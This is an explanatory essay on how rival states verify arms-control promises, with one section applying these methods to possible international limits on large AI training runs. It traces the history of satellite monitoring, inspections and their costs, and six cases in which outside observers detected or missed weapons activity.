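# Cheap monitoring, mutual transparency between rival states, and arms control for AI

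## How rival states check each other's promises

In arms control, states that may one day fight each other agree to limit weapons or military activities. Such states do not take each other's word, so an agreement usually depends on each side being able to check whether the other is keeping it. For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on their own spy satellites for this. Commercial satellites, cheap sensors and automated image analysis now give many more governments, as well as private groups, part of that capacity. People disagree about whether this will let rivals limit things they could not limit before, and the debate now extends to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

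### A promise about missile silos

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972) on offensive nuclear forces, one of two agreements produced by the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. Its first article barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July of that year. In practice a fixed launcher meant a silo, a hardened shaft in the ground that holds one missile. Few weapons are easier to limit, because silos are large and don't move. Even so, an ambiguity about the promise arose within a year.

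In 1973 American intelligence noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at several launch sites. If the silos were for missiles, the Soviet Union had broken Article I of the SALT I Interim Agreement. Soviet officials said they were hardened launch-control posts. According to a State Department account printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), American analysts gathered more intelligence, diplomats raised the matter again in 1975 and 1976, and the United States closed the question in early 1977 after concluding that the Soviet explanation was true. Clearing up the false alarm took about four years.

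*Monitoring* is collecting information about what another state is doing, which here meant detecting the Soviet shafts and watching the work on them. *Verification* is judging, from that and any other information, whether the state is keeping an agreement. The first reports fitted both a forbidden missile silo and a permitted command post, so they could not settle whether the Soviet Union was complying. Sidney Graybeal, who had represented the United States on the joint commission where the two governments raised such questions, told senators in 1979 that intelligence agencies report on Soviet activities, and policymakers decide whether those activities violate an agreement and what to do about it.

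The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 background paper for the US Congress, describes a longer process. The treaty's wording defines what each side may do, monitoring systems collect data, and analysts use the data to assess what the other side is doing, with some uncertainty remaining. Political leaders then decide whether the assessment shows compliance, and if they think it doesn't, they try to resolve the matter with the other side. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) notes that the American and Soviet (later Russian) governments never set up an independent body to rule on their disputes, so each decided for itself whether the other was complying.

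The Soviet Union was also watching the United States, and it complained about the shelters over American missile silos. For years, American crews had covered their Minuteman silos to keep the weather off during building work. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, up from 300 or 700, and between four and twelve of them stood over silos at any given time. Soviet officials said that this could count as deliberate concealment. The Americans denied it, but they cut the size of the shelters by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979 so that the Soviet Union would have a clear view of the silos.

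Such concessions serve *mutual transparency*, in which each rival can see enough of the other's relevant activity to rely on it. This falls well short of general openness. The Congressional Research Service notes that a state needs a narrower set of facts to verify a treaty than its intelligence services would like to have. For example, Moscow needed to know what stood over a Minuteman silo, but not how accurate the missile was.

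### Where the information comes from

A state can learn about a rival's silos from its own instruments, from what the rival chooses to show it, and from visits. These methods differ mostly in how much cooperation they require from the rival.

*National technical means* are the satellites, radars and signals collection that a state uses to monitor another country from outside its territory. Governments would run these systems even without a treaty, because they supply ordinary military intelligence. The SALT negotiators left the term undefined. In a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass gives the usual American explanation that the Soviet Union would not openly accept American intelligence-gathering from third countries as legitimate, and the United States would not sign a definition that left it out. Krass also thought the vagueness was useful because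 it let each side introduce new technology without further negotiation.

A state can use national technical means without its rival's permission, but it still depends on the rival's restraint. In Article V of the *Interim Agreement*, each side promised not to interfere with the other's systems or impede them through deliberate concealment. The negotiators had also agreed that silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. When a large net appeared over a Soviet test silo in early 1977, the United States objected that it might hide a change in size. Soviet officials replied that the concealment rule did not apply to that activity, but they later removed the net.

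*Cooperative measures* are steps the monitored state takes to make itself visible. It may declare how many missiles it has and where they are, give notice before moving them, or leave them in the open for a time so that foreign satellites can photograph them. The 1979 SALT II treaty, for instance, required that bombers able to carry nuclear cruise missiles look different from similar bombers that could not. These measures take some effort and reduce the monitored state's secrecy, but they make the monitor's job much easier. Once a state has declared its missile bases and promised to keep its missiles there, a missile anywhere else is evidence of a violation, regardless of why it is there.

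*On-site inspection*, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility, is the most demanding cooperative measure because the host has to let the inspectors in. Inspectors can check things that satellite images cannot show, such as how many warheads a missile carries. In the first eleven months of New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty, American teams carried out 16 inspections and Russian teams 17, and the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications.

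### How much checking is enough

No combination of these sources will reveal every violation. American officials in the 1970s therefore used a standard they called *adequate verification*. A treaty met it if the United States was highly confident that it could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and cancel out the violator's advantage.

The dismantling of old Soviet silos shows how the size of a violation can affect the response. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union to put more missiles on submarines if it dismantled older launchers by agreed procedures and on an agreed schedule. In 1976, Soviet officials admitted that they had not finished dismantling 41 of the 51 launchers due on time. This plainly breached the procedures, but a late demolition adds little to an arsenal, and the American response was proportionate. The United States demanded that no more submarines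 with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the work was complete, and the Soviet Union agreed and finished it. American analysts continued to notice minor lapses at such sites, but the old launchers could not fire missiles or be restored quickly, which was the analysts' main concern.

The *response window* is the period between the start of a violation and the point at which a response comes too late. In 1973 and 1974, American observers came to believe that a radar belonging to the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, had tracked ballistic missiles in flight. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of SALT I, banned testing such radars for missile defence. But a working defence would have required much more testing, and extensive changes to the rest of the system that the Americans could have observed. The tracking was only a possible first step, so the Americans could raise it early,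 while the evidence was still ambiguous. The radar activity stopped soon afterwards.

Imperfect monitoring can also deter cheating. A government that wants a militarily useful advantage has to hide a whole programme. According to Graybeal, hiding it causes delays, adds expense, and makes the weapons less reliable because nobody dares to test them fully. He added that the risk of exposure is always greater than zero.

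The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax. Its officials argued that the Soviet Union would break rules even when doing so brought no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it could not detect such breaches and respond. They called their own, stricter standard "effective verification". The two standards differed less in practice. When the negotiator Paul Nitze defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of detecting a militarily meaningful deployment, which is nearly the same as the older standard. The administration had a point, though, since a minor breach may indicate how a state will treat its other promises.

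Deciding how much checking is adequate therefore requires judgment as well as measurement. Graybeal told the senators that the answer depends partly on what one believes deters an attack. Someone who thinks a small retaliatory force is enough can accept a fair amount of doubt about the other side's numbers, unlike someone who thinks the balance is delicate.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

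AI has entered this discussion because some researchers expect advanced systems to endanger international security and fear that a race between states will leave too little time for safeguards. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, start from that fear and ask how states could detect cheating on an agreement to slow the race. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China keep competing but each values warning of what the other is about to build. Computation is the obvious thing to monitor in either case.

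An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, which is most of the work in building and running an AI model. Computing capacity is commonly measured in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A data centre houses AI chips, often thousands of them, along with the cables that link them into one machine and the equipment that powers and cools them. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. A *training run* is the computation that produces a model. The chips process a vast body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs.

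Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single step of arithmetic. A *compute threshold* is an agreed amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which rules apply. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers have gone well beyond that since, but the number is convenient for a rough calculation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. Suppose that 10,000 of them manage 40 per cent of that rate:

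10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With 100 chips the same run would take nearly eight years. Anyone who wants the model soon therefore needs thousands of chips, enough electricity to run them and somewhere to house them, which makes large training a physical industrial activity as well as software engineering. The chips also come from a concentrated supply chain. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that controls on chips are easier to verify than controls on data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects. Much of the evidence of a large training run also appears before the model is finished.

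A threshold on training computation is still only a proxy for what a model can do, which is what worries people. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a run under the limit may in time produce the capabilities the limit was meant to catch. Developers can also improve a model's answers without a new training run by giving it more computation when it is in use. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers will learn to spread one run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

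### Two states declare their largest runs

Daley proposes a simple agreement between the United States and China. Neither state would carry out a training run above a set threshold unless it had declared the run in advance and the other could monitor it. The agreement would not limit what either state may build.

The terms used for verifying missile silos also apply to AI. Satellite images, customs records and estimates of electricity use count as national technical means. The declarations are cooperative measures, and inspectors could visit the data centres. Wasil and colleagues add hardware-based methods, such as chips that report their location or any unauthorised use. Adequate verification would mean detecting an undeclared training run big enough to matter while there was still time to respond.

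AI is harder to monitor than missile silos for two reasons. A silo has one use, whereas the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and a satellite image of the roof will not show which. A state could therefore hide a forbidden training run in a known data centre or build a secret one. Rivals may also have little time to respond. The run in the calculation above ends within a month and produces a file that people can copy, so detecting it afterwards would give them no warning.

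Better instruments may help with both difficulties, but a state must also be willing to let a rival use them, and the nuclear precedents suggest that this willingness is hard to secure. In the early arguments over atomic weapons, Krass writes in the SIPRI book, Americans regarded promises to disarm without assurance of control as empty gestures, while the Soviet government regarded inspection without disarmament as little better than espionage. In 1963 the two governments were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the governments also had to negotiate inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. As Daley observes, these figures were political judgements rather than seismologists' estimates. They reflected how much doubt each government could bear, given that inspectors can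 also spy. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests. An agreement on training runs would likewise require each state to be able to see the other's large runs and to accept being watched itself.

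## What monitoring cost and covered in the 1980s, and what it costs and covers now

In the late 1980s the sharpest satellite photographs belonged to the American and Soviet intelligence services, which shared them with almost nobody. Everyone else could buy pictures from two civilian systems, the American Landsat and the French SPOT. Commercial pictures have since come much closer in sharpness to the secret ones, and pictures as detailed as SPOT's are now free. Inspections have not become similarly cheap, because most of their cost is people's time.

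### Buying a satellite picture in the 1980s

Each pixel in a digital satellite image records the light from one patch of ground. The width of that patch is the image's *resolution*, which roughly limits what an analyst can make out. At 10 metres an analyst can see individual buildings and streets, according to *Commercial Newsgathering From Space* (1987), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technology. At 1 metre an analyst can tell a car from a bus, though perhaps not from a pickup truck. Landsat's best instrument had a resolution of 30 metres. SPOT, which went into orbit in February 1986, managed 20 metres in colour and 10 in black and white. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellites Show a World of Secrets*, an article from the same year, put the resolution of American spy satellites at better than six inches (15 centimetres).

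A buyer also had to wait for the satellite to pass overhead. Each Landsat passed over the same ground every 16 days. SPOT repeated its track every 26 days, but it could tilt its cameras sideways, which gave it seven chances to photograph a place in that time. But only about one in five of the images from SPOT's first months was free of cloud.

Delivery added more delay. A participant told the Office of Technology Assessment that EOSAT, the company that took over Landsat in 1985, needed four to five weeks to supply an image it had not already processed. The satellites were sending down about 100 images a day, but EOSAT could process only about 20. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, EOSAT delivered pictures within a day, but only because a satellite happened to be in position and the staff set aside all other work.

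In 1980 the US government charged $200 for a digital Landsat image. By 1989 EOSAT was charging $3,600 for one from a newer, higher-resolution instrument. Draeger, Holm and colleagues (1997) report in *The Availability of Landsat Data* that sales of photographic products fell from about 128,000 in 1980 to under 4,000 in 1989, while sales of digital tapes roughly doubled to 9,100. Colleges and universities bought more than 25,000 photographs and 270 tapes for $177,000 in 1976. In 1988 they paid $330,000 for about 400 photographs and 380 tapes. By the late 1980s the main buyers were a few government agencies and some corporations, though Draeger and colleagues acknowledge that price was not the only reason. Anyone could buy a picture of a Soviet base, but few people outside government could afford to buy them regularly.

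### What the same money buys now

Two US policy changes opened up the market for satellite images. In 1994 the United States began to let companies launch satellites with a resolution of 1 metre or better, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to reach that standard, went into orbit in 1999. Then in 2008 the US Geological Survey (USGS) made Landsat images free. According to the USGS, a single image cost $4,000 in 1995, and one professor's graduate students built their research around the only image they could afford. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites now supply free images at 10 metres, SPOT's best resolution in 1986.

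SatSummit's *Satellite Providers* lists prices per square kilometre for the sharper images that companies still sell. The list is undated, but the satellite ages it gives date it to about 2022. A 1980s price for SPOT is harder to find, but the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing in Economic Development* gives $1,500 for a colour image covering 60 by 60 kilometres, apparently as a projection from before the launch. The calculation here assumes that the sharper black-and-white image cost the same, because LandInfo's *SPOT Satellite Imagery*, a reseller's much later price list, lists the same price for both. It also multiplies 1980s prices by 2.5 to adjust roughly for US consumer price inflation up to 2022.

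| Satellite | Date of price | Resolution | Returns to the same place | Price per km² | Price per km² in 2022 dollars | Price per million pixels in 2022 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 5 | 1989 | 30 m | every 16 days | $0.125 | $0.31 | $280 |
| SPOT 1 | mid-1980s | 10 m | 7 chances in 26 days | $0.42 | $1.04 | $104 |
| Sentinel-2 (two satellites) | about 2022 | 10 m | every 5 days | free | free | free |
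| SPOT 6 and 7 | about 2022 | 1.5 m | daily | $5.15 | $5.15 | $12 |
| Pléiades (two satellites) | about 2022 | 50 cm | daily | $13 | $13 | $3.25 |
| WorldView-2 | about 2022 | 46 cm | every 1.1 days | $17.50 | $17.50 | $3.70 |

Commercial satellite images now cost more per square kilometre than they did in the 1980s, even after inflation, but much less per pixel. A square kilometre holds 10,000 pixels at the resolution of SPOT 1 and 4 million at that of Pléiades, a pair of French satellites, so a million pixels cost about a thirtieth of what they did. The comparison is rough, because the pixel count ignores the several bands of light recorded in one Landsat image and the modern figures are list prices. *The SPOT Advantage*, a page from another reseller, Apollo Mapping, lists archive images from SPOT 6 and 7 at $4.75 per square kilometre and states that new images cost more.

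Anyone can buy from these lists, though governments sometimes impose limits. The spy satellites probably still take sharper pictures, since 15 centimetres is much finer than 46. But a small state with no space programme can now buy much sharper pictures than any on sale in 1988.

### Why the price of detail fell

Sharp images used to need very expensive satellites, partly because they contained so much data. Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels in the same area. Landsat's 30-metre instrument produced 85 million bits a second, and the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 5-metre instrument covering an equally wide strip would produce 36 times as much, or 3,060 million. Even with a narrower strip or compressed data, the satellite would have had to transmit far more than Landsat did, and the ground station would have had to process it. Participants in the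 Office's workshop thought that a 5-metre satellite system for the news media would cost between $215 million and $470 million to set up and another $10 million to $15 million a year to run. If four television networks each used one image every night, each image would cost between $35,000 and $73,000, when the average news story cost less than $5,000 to produce. A system with a resolution of 1 metre might have cost billions of dollars.

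The American government was already spending that sort of money. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), which used only unclassified sources, put the price of a KH-11, the main American photographic satellite, at $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion. Each lasted three or four years. It estimated that only two or three imaging satellites were in orbit at a time.

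By the mid-1990s better technology was already reducing the cost of the instruments, according to an account in *Photogrammetric Week '95* (1995). Ordinary advances in electronics and computing then caused much of the further fall in cost. They also allowed satellites to become smaller. The American company Planet photographs most of the world's land every day at a resolution of 3 to 4 metres, and many of its satellites are about the size of a shoebox.

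Launches became cheaper too, though lighter satellites mattered more. The Congressional Budget Office attributed about $200 million of a KH-11's price to its launch and believed the satellite was similar in size to the Hubble Space Telescope, which weighs about 11 tonnes. At that weight, the launch cost roughly $18,000 a kilogram, or $45,000 in today's money. In the mid-2020s an operator could put a small satellite on a shared SpaceX rocket for about $6,000 a kilogram. At that rate, launching a 100-kilogram satellite costs about $600,000, compared with $200 million for a KH-11.

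Commercial prices also depend on a very large customer. The US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, has committed $3.2 billion over ten years to Maxar, the American company behind the WorldView satellites, according to the trade site Geoawesome. A contract of that size lets a company sell to everyone else at prices that alone might not have paid for the satellites. It comes to $320 million a year, compared with about $1 billion a year in today's money for a single KH-11 over its working life, though the government controlled the KH-11 completely and got sharper pictures from it.

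### Cloud, darkness and radar

The satellites in the table are optical, which means they record reflected sunlight. They produce images that look like photographs, but they are no use at night or through cloud.

A radar satellite illuminates the ground with pulses of microwaves, which pass through cloud, and records the echoes. An antenna small enough to fit on a satellite would normally produce a very blurred image. But the satellite moves at more than 7 kilometres a second, so a computer can combine echoes received at many points along its path as if one enormous antenna had received them all. Engineers call this synthetic-aperture radar.

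Radar images take practice to read. Brightness shows how strongly a surface reflects microwaves back to the satellite, so metal objects and the corners of buildings look bright while a smooth runway looks black. Tall structures seem to lean towards the satellite. Radar is good at showing that a ship has left its berth or that trucks have gathered in a field overnight, but it shows colour and markings poorly.

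In 1990 only superpowers had radar imaging satellites. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the American one, Lacrosse, cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that one or two were in orbit. Companies such as ICEYE in Finland and Umbra in the United States now sell radar images with a resolution finer than a metre. A monitor who uses both optical and radar satellites no longer has to wait for good weather, although neither kind can show what is under an ordinary factory roof.

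### Watching 500 sites every week

Suppose a government wants a new picture of each of 500 sites in a rival's territory every week. This is more than most treaties need. The 1987 INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, covered 117 declared sites in the Soviet Union. Assume that each site fits inside a square 10 kilometres across and needs its own picture, and that the government pays list price and only for usable images.

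500 sites × 52 weeks = 26,000 images a year

In the late 1980s the buyer had to take a whole SPOT image each time:

26,000 × $1,500 = $39 million a year, or about $98 million in 2022 dollars

Around 2022 the buyer could order only the 100 square kilometres that mattered, which is Apollo Mapping's minimum for SPOT 6 and 7:

26,000 × 100 × $5.15 = about $13 million a year, at a resolution of 1.5 metres

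26,000 × 100 × $13 = about $34 million a year, at 50 centimetres

The bill falls to about a seventh for pictures nearly seven times as sharp, or to about a third for pictures twenty times as sharp. Most of the saving comes from buying a smaller area. In the 1980s, a customer who wanted to see 100 square kilometres had to pay for 3,600. If each SPOT image had covered five of the sites, the old bill would have been about $20 million in 2022 dollars, and the new 50-centimetre pictures would cost more.

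The larger difference is that a buyer in the 1980s could not have obtained weekly pictures of each site at all. The system available then had seven chances to photograph a site every 26 days, or about 98 a year. If one image in five is clear, that leaves about 20 usable pictures, not the 52 needed for weekly coverage. On the same assumption, a satellite system that can return daily gets about 73. The one-in-five figure refers to whole images, and a small site will be clear more often, but the 1980s system would still have missed many weeks. Sentinel-2, whose images are free, would also miss many weeks, because it passes every five days, or 73 times a year, and gets only about 15 fully clear images. A government relying on free optical pictures would see each site about once a month, which is enough to follow the digging of a missile silo but not the movements of a mobile launcher.

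Analysts then have to examine the images. If each image takes an hour, and each analyst works 1,700 hours a year at a total cost of $150,000, the job needs 15 analysts and costs about $2.3 million. These figures are assumptions, but they suggest that analysts would have added only 2 to 3 per cent to the price of the images in the 1980s, whereas they make up nearly the whole cost when the images are free.

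### Earthquakes, seals and shipping records

An underground nuclear explosion sends out waves that distant seismographs can detect, but the strength of the signal depends on the local rock as well as on the size of the bomb. In 1990 remote measurements of a bomb's power were typically wrong by 50 per cent or more, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The United States therefore wanted to put its own equipment at the Soviet test site. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the explosion destroyed it, which let them measure the bomb's power to within about 30 per cent.

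The extra accuracy was expensive. Monitoring two treaties that limited the size of explosions would cost the United States between $50 million and $100 million a year, assuming it monitored two to six Soviet tests annually. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* (1991) pointed out that the two countries had kept to the same limits for the previous 15 years with no formal policing. The Congressional Budget Office also expected that after several years the remote instruments could match the cable, because scientists would know how the rock at each site behaved. Joint measurements would make later monitoring cheaper, even if seismographs did not get cheaper.

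States today can also draw on the monitoring network built for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It has seismographs, instruments that detect the sound of explosions in the sea and the air, and stations that sample the air for radioactive material. Air sampling can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, which a seismograph cannot do alone. Governments fund the network through joint contributions and share its data, so there is no market price to compare with that of satellite images.

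Cameras and seals on a weapon or a storage site have never been the expensive part of an inspection. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a tag is a hard-to-copy label that identifies a particular weapon. The Congressional Budget Office thought that tags for mobile missiles would be inexpensive to make, though developing them might not be. Cheaper electronics do not remove the need for the rival's permission, because somebody has to attach the tags. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that cameras and measuring equipment also need the rival's participation.

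Commercial records are the newest source, and they have no real 1980s price to compare with. Large merchant ships now broadcast their identity and position by radio, and companies collect the signals by satellite and sell access to the tracks. Other firms sell searchable customs and company records that an investigator once had to request from one office at a time. These records are cheap for the analyst because someone else produces them for ordinary business. That also makes them weak evidence, since a captain can switch off the transmitter and a company can import goods under a misleading description.

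### Analysts and inspectors

Software now does part of the analysts' work. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a news organisation might need high-speed mainframe computers just to turn raw satellite data into pictures. An ordinary computer can now line up two images of the same place and mark what has changed, so an analyst need not spend an hour on an unchanged site. If the software dismissed nine pictures in ten, two analysts could do the work of the 15 in the example above. But it would have to miss very little, and analysts would still have to do the hardest part. American satellites easily found the unfamiliar Soviet shafts in 1973, but settling their purpose took years.

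Few people in the news media could interpret satellite images when news organizations first bought them. One journalist told the Office of Technology Assessment that nobody at his network could make sense of its pictures of Chernobyl. The company that processed them offered to send an expert the following week, because its usual customers were geologists. Broadcasters then announced that two reactors were burning when only one was. Another participant said that a competent analyst would have looked for the second reactor's cooling water. A third replied that this was easy to say afterwards, since a news desk can't know in advance whether it will need an expert on reactors or on forests. A verification agency has a narrower subject and can train people for it, but it must keep paying them in years when nothing suspicious happens.

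In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of five agreements then under negotiation or awaiting ratification, covering long-range nuclear weapons, conventional forces in Europe, nuclear testing and chemical weapons. It expected them to cost the United States $0.6 billion to $3.0 billion at the start, and $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion a year after that. Consumer prices have risen by a factor of about 2.5 since 1990, so in today's money that is $1.6 billion to $7.6 billion at the start, and $0.5 billion to $1.7 billion a year after that. These totals include inspections and the destruction of weapons but not satellites, on which the United States was already spending many billions a year, far more than the inspections would cost. The office expected smaller forces to eventually save at least $9 billion a year, which would outweigh the cost of the agreements if they held.

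The estimate for a single inspection is simple enough to check. A short-notice visit to a Soviet base needed ten people for two to seven days. The study doubled the time to allow for preparation, debriefing and rest, and priced each person at $250 a day:

10 people × 2 days × 2 × $250 = $10,000

10 people × 7 days × 2 × $250 = $35,000

Flights added between $12,000 and $80,000. The total for one visit is between $55,000 and $290,000 in today's money, almost all of it for wages and aircraft. Better cameras do little to reduce either expense. Recent figures are hard to find, because American and Russian teams last inspected each other's nuclear bases under New START in early 2020. The budgets of international inspectorates cover too many other duties for readers to work out the cost of one such visit.

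Inspections cost the most when inspectors had to check what was inside something. Under the INF treaty, the United States kept a permanent team of about 30 people outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia. The plant made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and the Americans wanted to be sure that no banned SS-20 left it inside an SS-25's casing. Satellites could photograph the casing but not its contents, so the United States installed an X-ray machine that cost about $40 million, including development. The Soviets worried that the machine would reveal secrets about the SS-25. Running the site cost $10 million to $20 million a year in 1990 dollars. The Soviet Union kept a similar team outside a plant in Utah but relied on visual inspection.

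Being inspected could cost more than inspecting. Before the Soviet team settled in Utah, the United States reportedly spent about $100 million on making communications in the area harder to intercept. The Congressional Budget Office also expected hosting to cost more under START, the treaty on long-range weapons. It estimated that routine inspections in the Soviet Union would cost the United States $2 million to $5 million a year, while hosting Soviet teams would cost $5 million to $50 million. For visits to undeclared sites under suspicion, it estimated $1 million to $2 million for sending teams and up to $100 million for hosting them. A host has to provide escorts, cover equipment that the visitors have no right to see, and sometimes compensate a factory owner for stopping work.

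Cheap satellite images can save this money only when they make a visit unnecessary, as they do for some tasks. According to the study, satellites could confirm the demolition of missile silos and the removal of launch tubes from submarines without an inspector present, as they had already done under the SALT agreements. Both jobs take place in the open and leave something large enough to show up in the images.

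## What outside observers have found and missed without the target's consent

Satellites could confirm the demolition of Soviet silos partly because the Soviet Union had agreed to do the work in a way that was visible from space. Outside observers have also had to watch accidents, building sites and armies without such cooperation, and sometimes despite deliberate deception. Six well-documented cases suggest that observers do well with large, unusual objects in the open and badly with most other things.

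### Chernobyl, the Chinese silo fields and the army around Ukraine

The outside world first learned of the Chernobyl accident from radiation detectors. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later instruments at a Swedish nuclear power station picked up radioactive dust blown in from the Soviet Union. That evening Moscow issued a statement of a few sentences admitting to an accident. Landsat photographed the plant on 29 April and SPOT on 1 May. Landsat also records infrared light, and its image showed an intense hot spot at the reactor, so television viewers could see that the accident was worse than the Soviet statement implied. But nobody would have ordered the image without the radiation measurements, and the image could not settle an American news agency's claim that 2,000 people had died.

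In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, revealed that China was building about 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen. Eveleth had searched Planet's satellite images of northern China for the dome-shaped shelters that Chinese crews had already put over silos at a training ground. The shelters hid the shafts, but they stood about 3 kilometres apart in a grid that anyone who knew the pattern could recognise. In July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, reported a second field of about 110 silos near Hami. Outsiders announced the Yumen field about 15 months after work began there, and the Hami field after about four months.

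US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, responded that it had been warning about this growth all along, so its own satellites had probably found the silos earlier. The pictures could not show how many missiles China would put in the silos. Some Chinese commentators said the sites were wind farms, and some American analysts thought China might shuffle a few missiles among many silos. In 2023 the US Defense Department reported that China had loaded at least some of the silos, a judgement that probably drew on secret sources too.

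Russia massed troops near Ukraine twice in 2021 but invaded only after the second build-up, so the two episodes are a good test of whether images can reveal intentions. In the spring, satellite images and social-media videos showed armour moving towards the border, and in late April Russia announced that the troops would go home. The second build-up became public that autumn. On 1 November Politico published Maxar images of tanks and artillery parked in the open near the Russian town of Yelnya, almost four months before the invasion. Volunteers identified units from Russians' videos of passing military trains. By mid-February 2022 American officials estimated the force at 169,000 to 190,000 people.

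Allied governments could all see this force but disagreed about its purpose. American officials predicted an invasion, and later told the Washington Post they had relied on intercepted communications and human sources as well as images. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde that French intelligence had expected Russia to choose another option because conquering Ukraine would cost so much. Early on 24 February, Lewis's group noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps on the road from Belgorod to the border, where a radar image had shown a Russian column the day before. A few hours before Vladimir Putin announced the invasion, the group concluded that it was starting.

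### Failures in India, Syria and Iraq

In December 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The American ambassador showed an Indian official one of the pictures while urging India to stop, and the test did not go ahead. Indian engineers also learned from the episode what the satellites could see. Before the May 1998 tests they worked mostly at night, returned vehicles to their usual places by morning and buried the cables. According to press reports at the time, a satellite still photographed the final preparations some hours before the first explosions on 11 May, but the analysts were not on alert and looked at the pictures too late.

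The US government learned of the tests from India's announcement. Seismographs around the world recorded the explosions of 11 May, but seismologists found no trace of two much smaller ones that India said it set off two days later. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official American inquiry, partly blamed the surprise on an assumption that Indian leaders would reason as Americans did. India's new governing party had said in its election manifesto that it would exercise the option to acquire nuclear weapons, and this was a better clue to its intentions than anything visible at Pokhran.

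Syria hid a nuclear reactor for about six years. It began building the reactor in 2001 at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. The reactor resembled one at Yongbyon in North Korea, whose shape American analysts knew well, so the builders added extra walls and a false roof to disguise the outline. They also left out the visible air defences and heavy security that usually mark an important site. American officials said in 2008 that their analysts had noticed the building by 2005 but could not tell what it was.

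Photographs from inside a building in Syria were the decisive evidence that it was a reactor. According to later press accounts, Israeli agents copied them in early 2007 from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. Israel bombed the building that September. Private analysts found the site in commercial satellite images only in October, after they learned from news of the raid roughly where to look. American intelligence had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting the plutonium.

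In Iraq, analysts identified chemical weapons that did not exist. UN inspectors had left in 1998, so the United States relied heavily on satellite images of suspected sites. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, showed the UN Security Council pictures of bunkers at Taji. He said the bunkers held chemical munitions and identified a nearby truck as a decontamination vehicle, needed in case of an accident. A water tanker or fire engine can look much the same from above. Nine days later Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, who had by then returned to Iraq, told the Council that the movement of munitions at the site could just as easily have been routine. After the invasion, an American-led team searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

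The presidential commission that examined this failure in 2005 found a mistake especially relevant to cheap monitoring. Analysts had reported more activity at the suspected Iraqi sites, but the United States had also begun to photograph them more often, so at least some of the apparent increase may have come from the extra pictures. A monitor who moves from monthly to daily images will see more trucks even if the number of trucks stays the same.

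### Why some things are easier to find

A silo field is large, takes more than a year to build and is hard to mistake for anything else. The Syrian reactor was also large and fixed, but its builders fooled outside observers by making it look like an ordinary industrial building. Size therefore helps observers much less when a state can disguise an object or put it under a roof. At Pokhran the signs were small, and the engineers could remove most of them before daylight. The trucks at Taji were easy to see but had innocent uses.

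The value of more frequent images varied by case. Night-time radar images might have exposed some of the work at Pokhran if someone had looked at them in time. More pictures of the outside of Al Kibar would have added little once the false roof was on. In Iraq, more frequent images made matters worse. Analysts' prior beliefs also shaped how they read the evidence. They expected India to hold back and Iraq to cheat, and ambiguous pictures did not change their minds.

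This helps explain what states choose to limit. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that governments relying on their own sensors may be willing to negotiate only over things large enough for those sensors to see, such as ships and missiles. Better sensors would then make agreements on smaller objects possible. The six cases suggest that better sensors help with small objects in the open, but much less with activities a state can carry out indoors or explain as something else.

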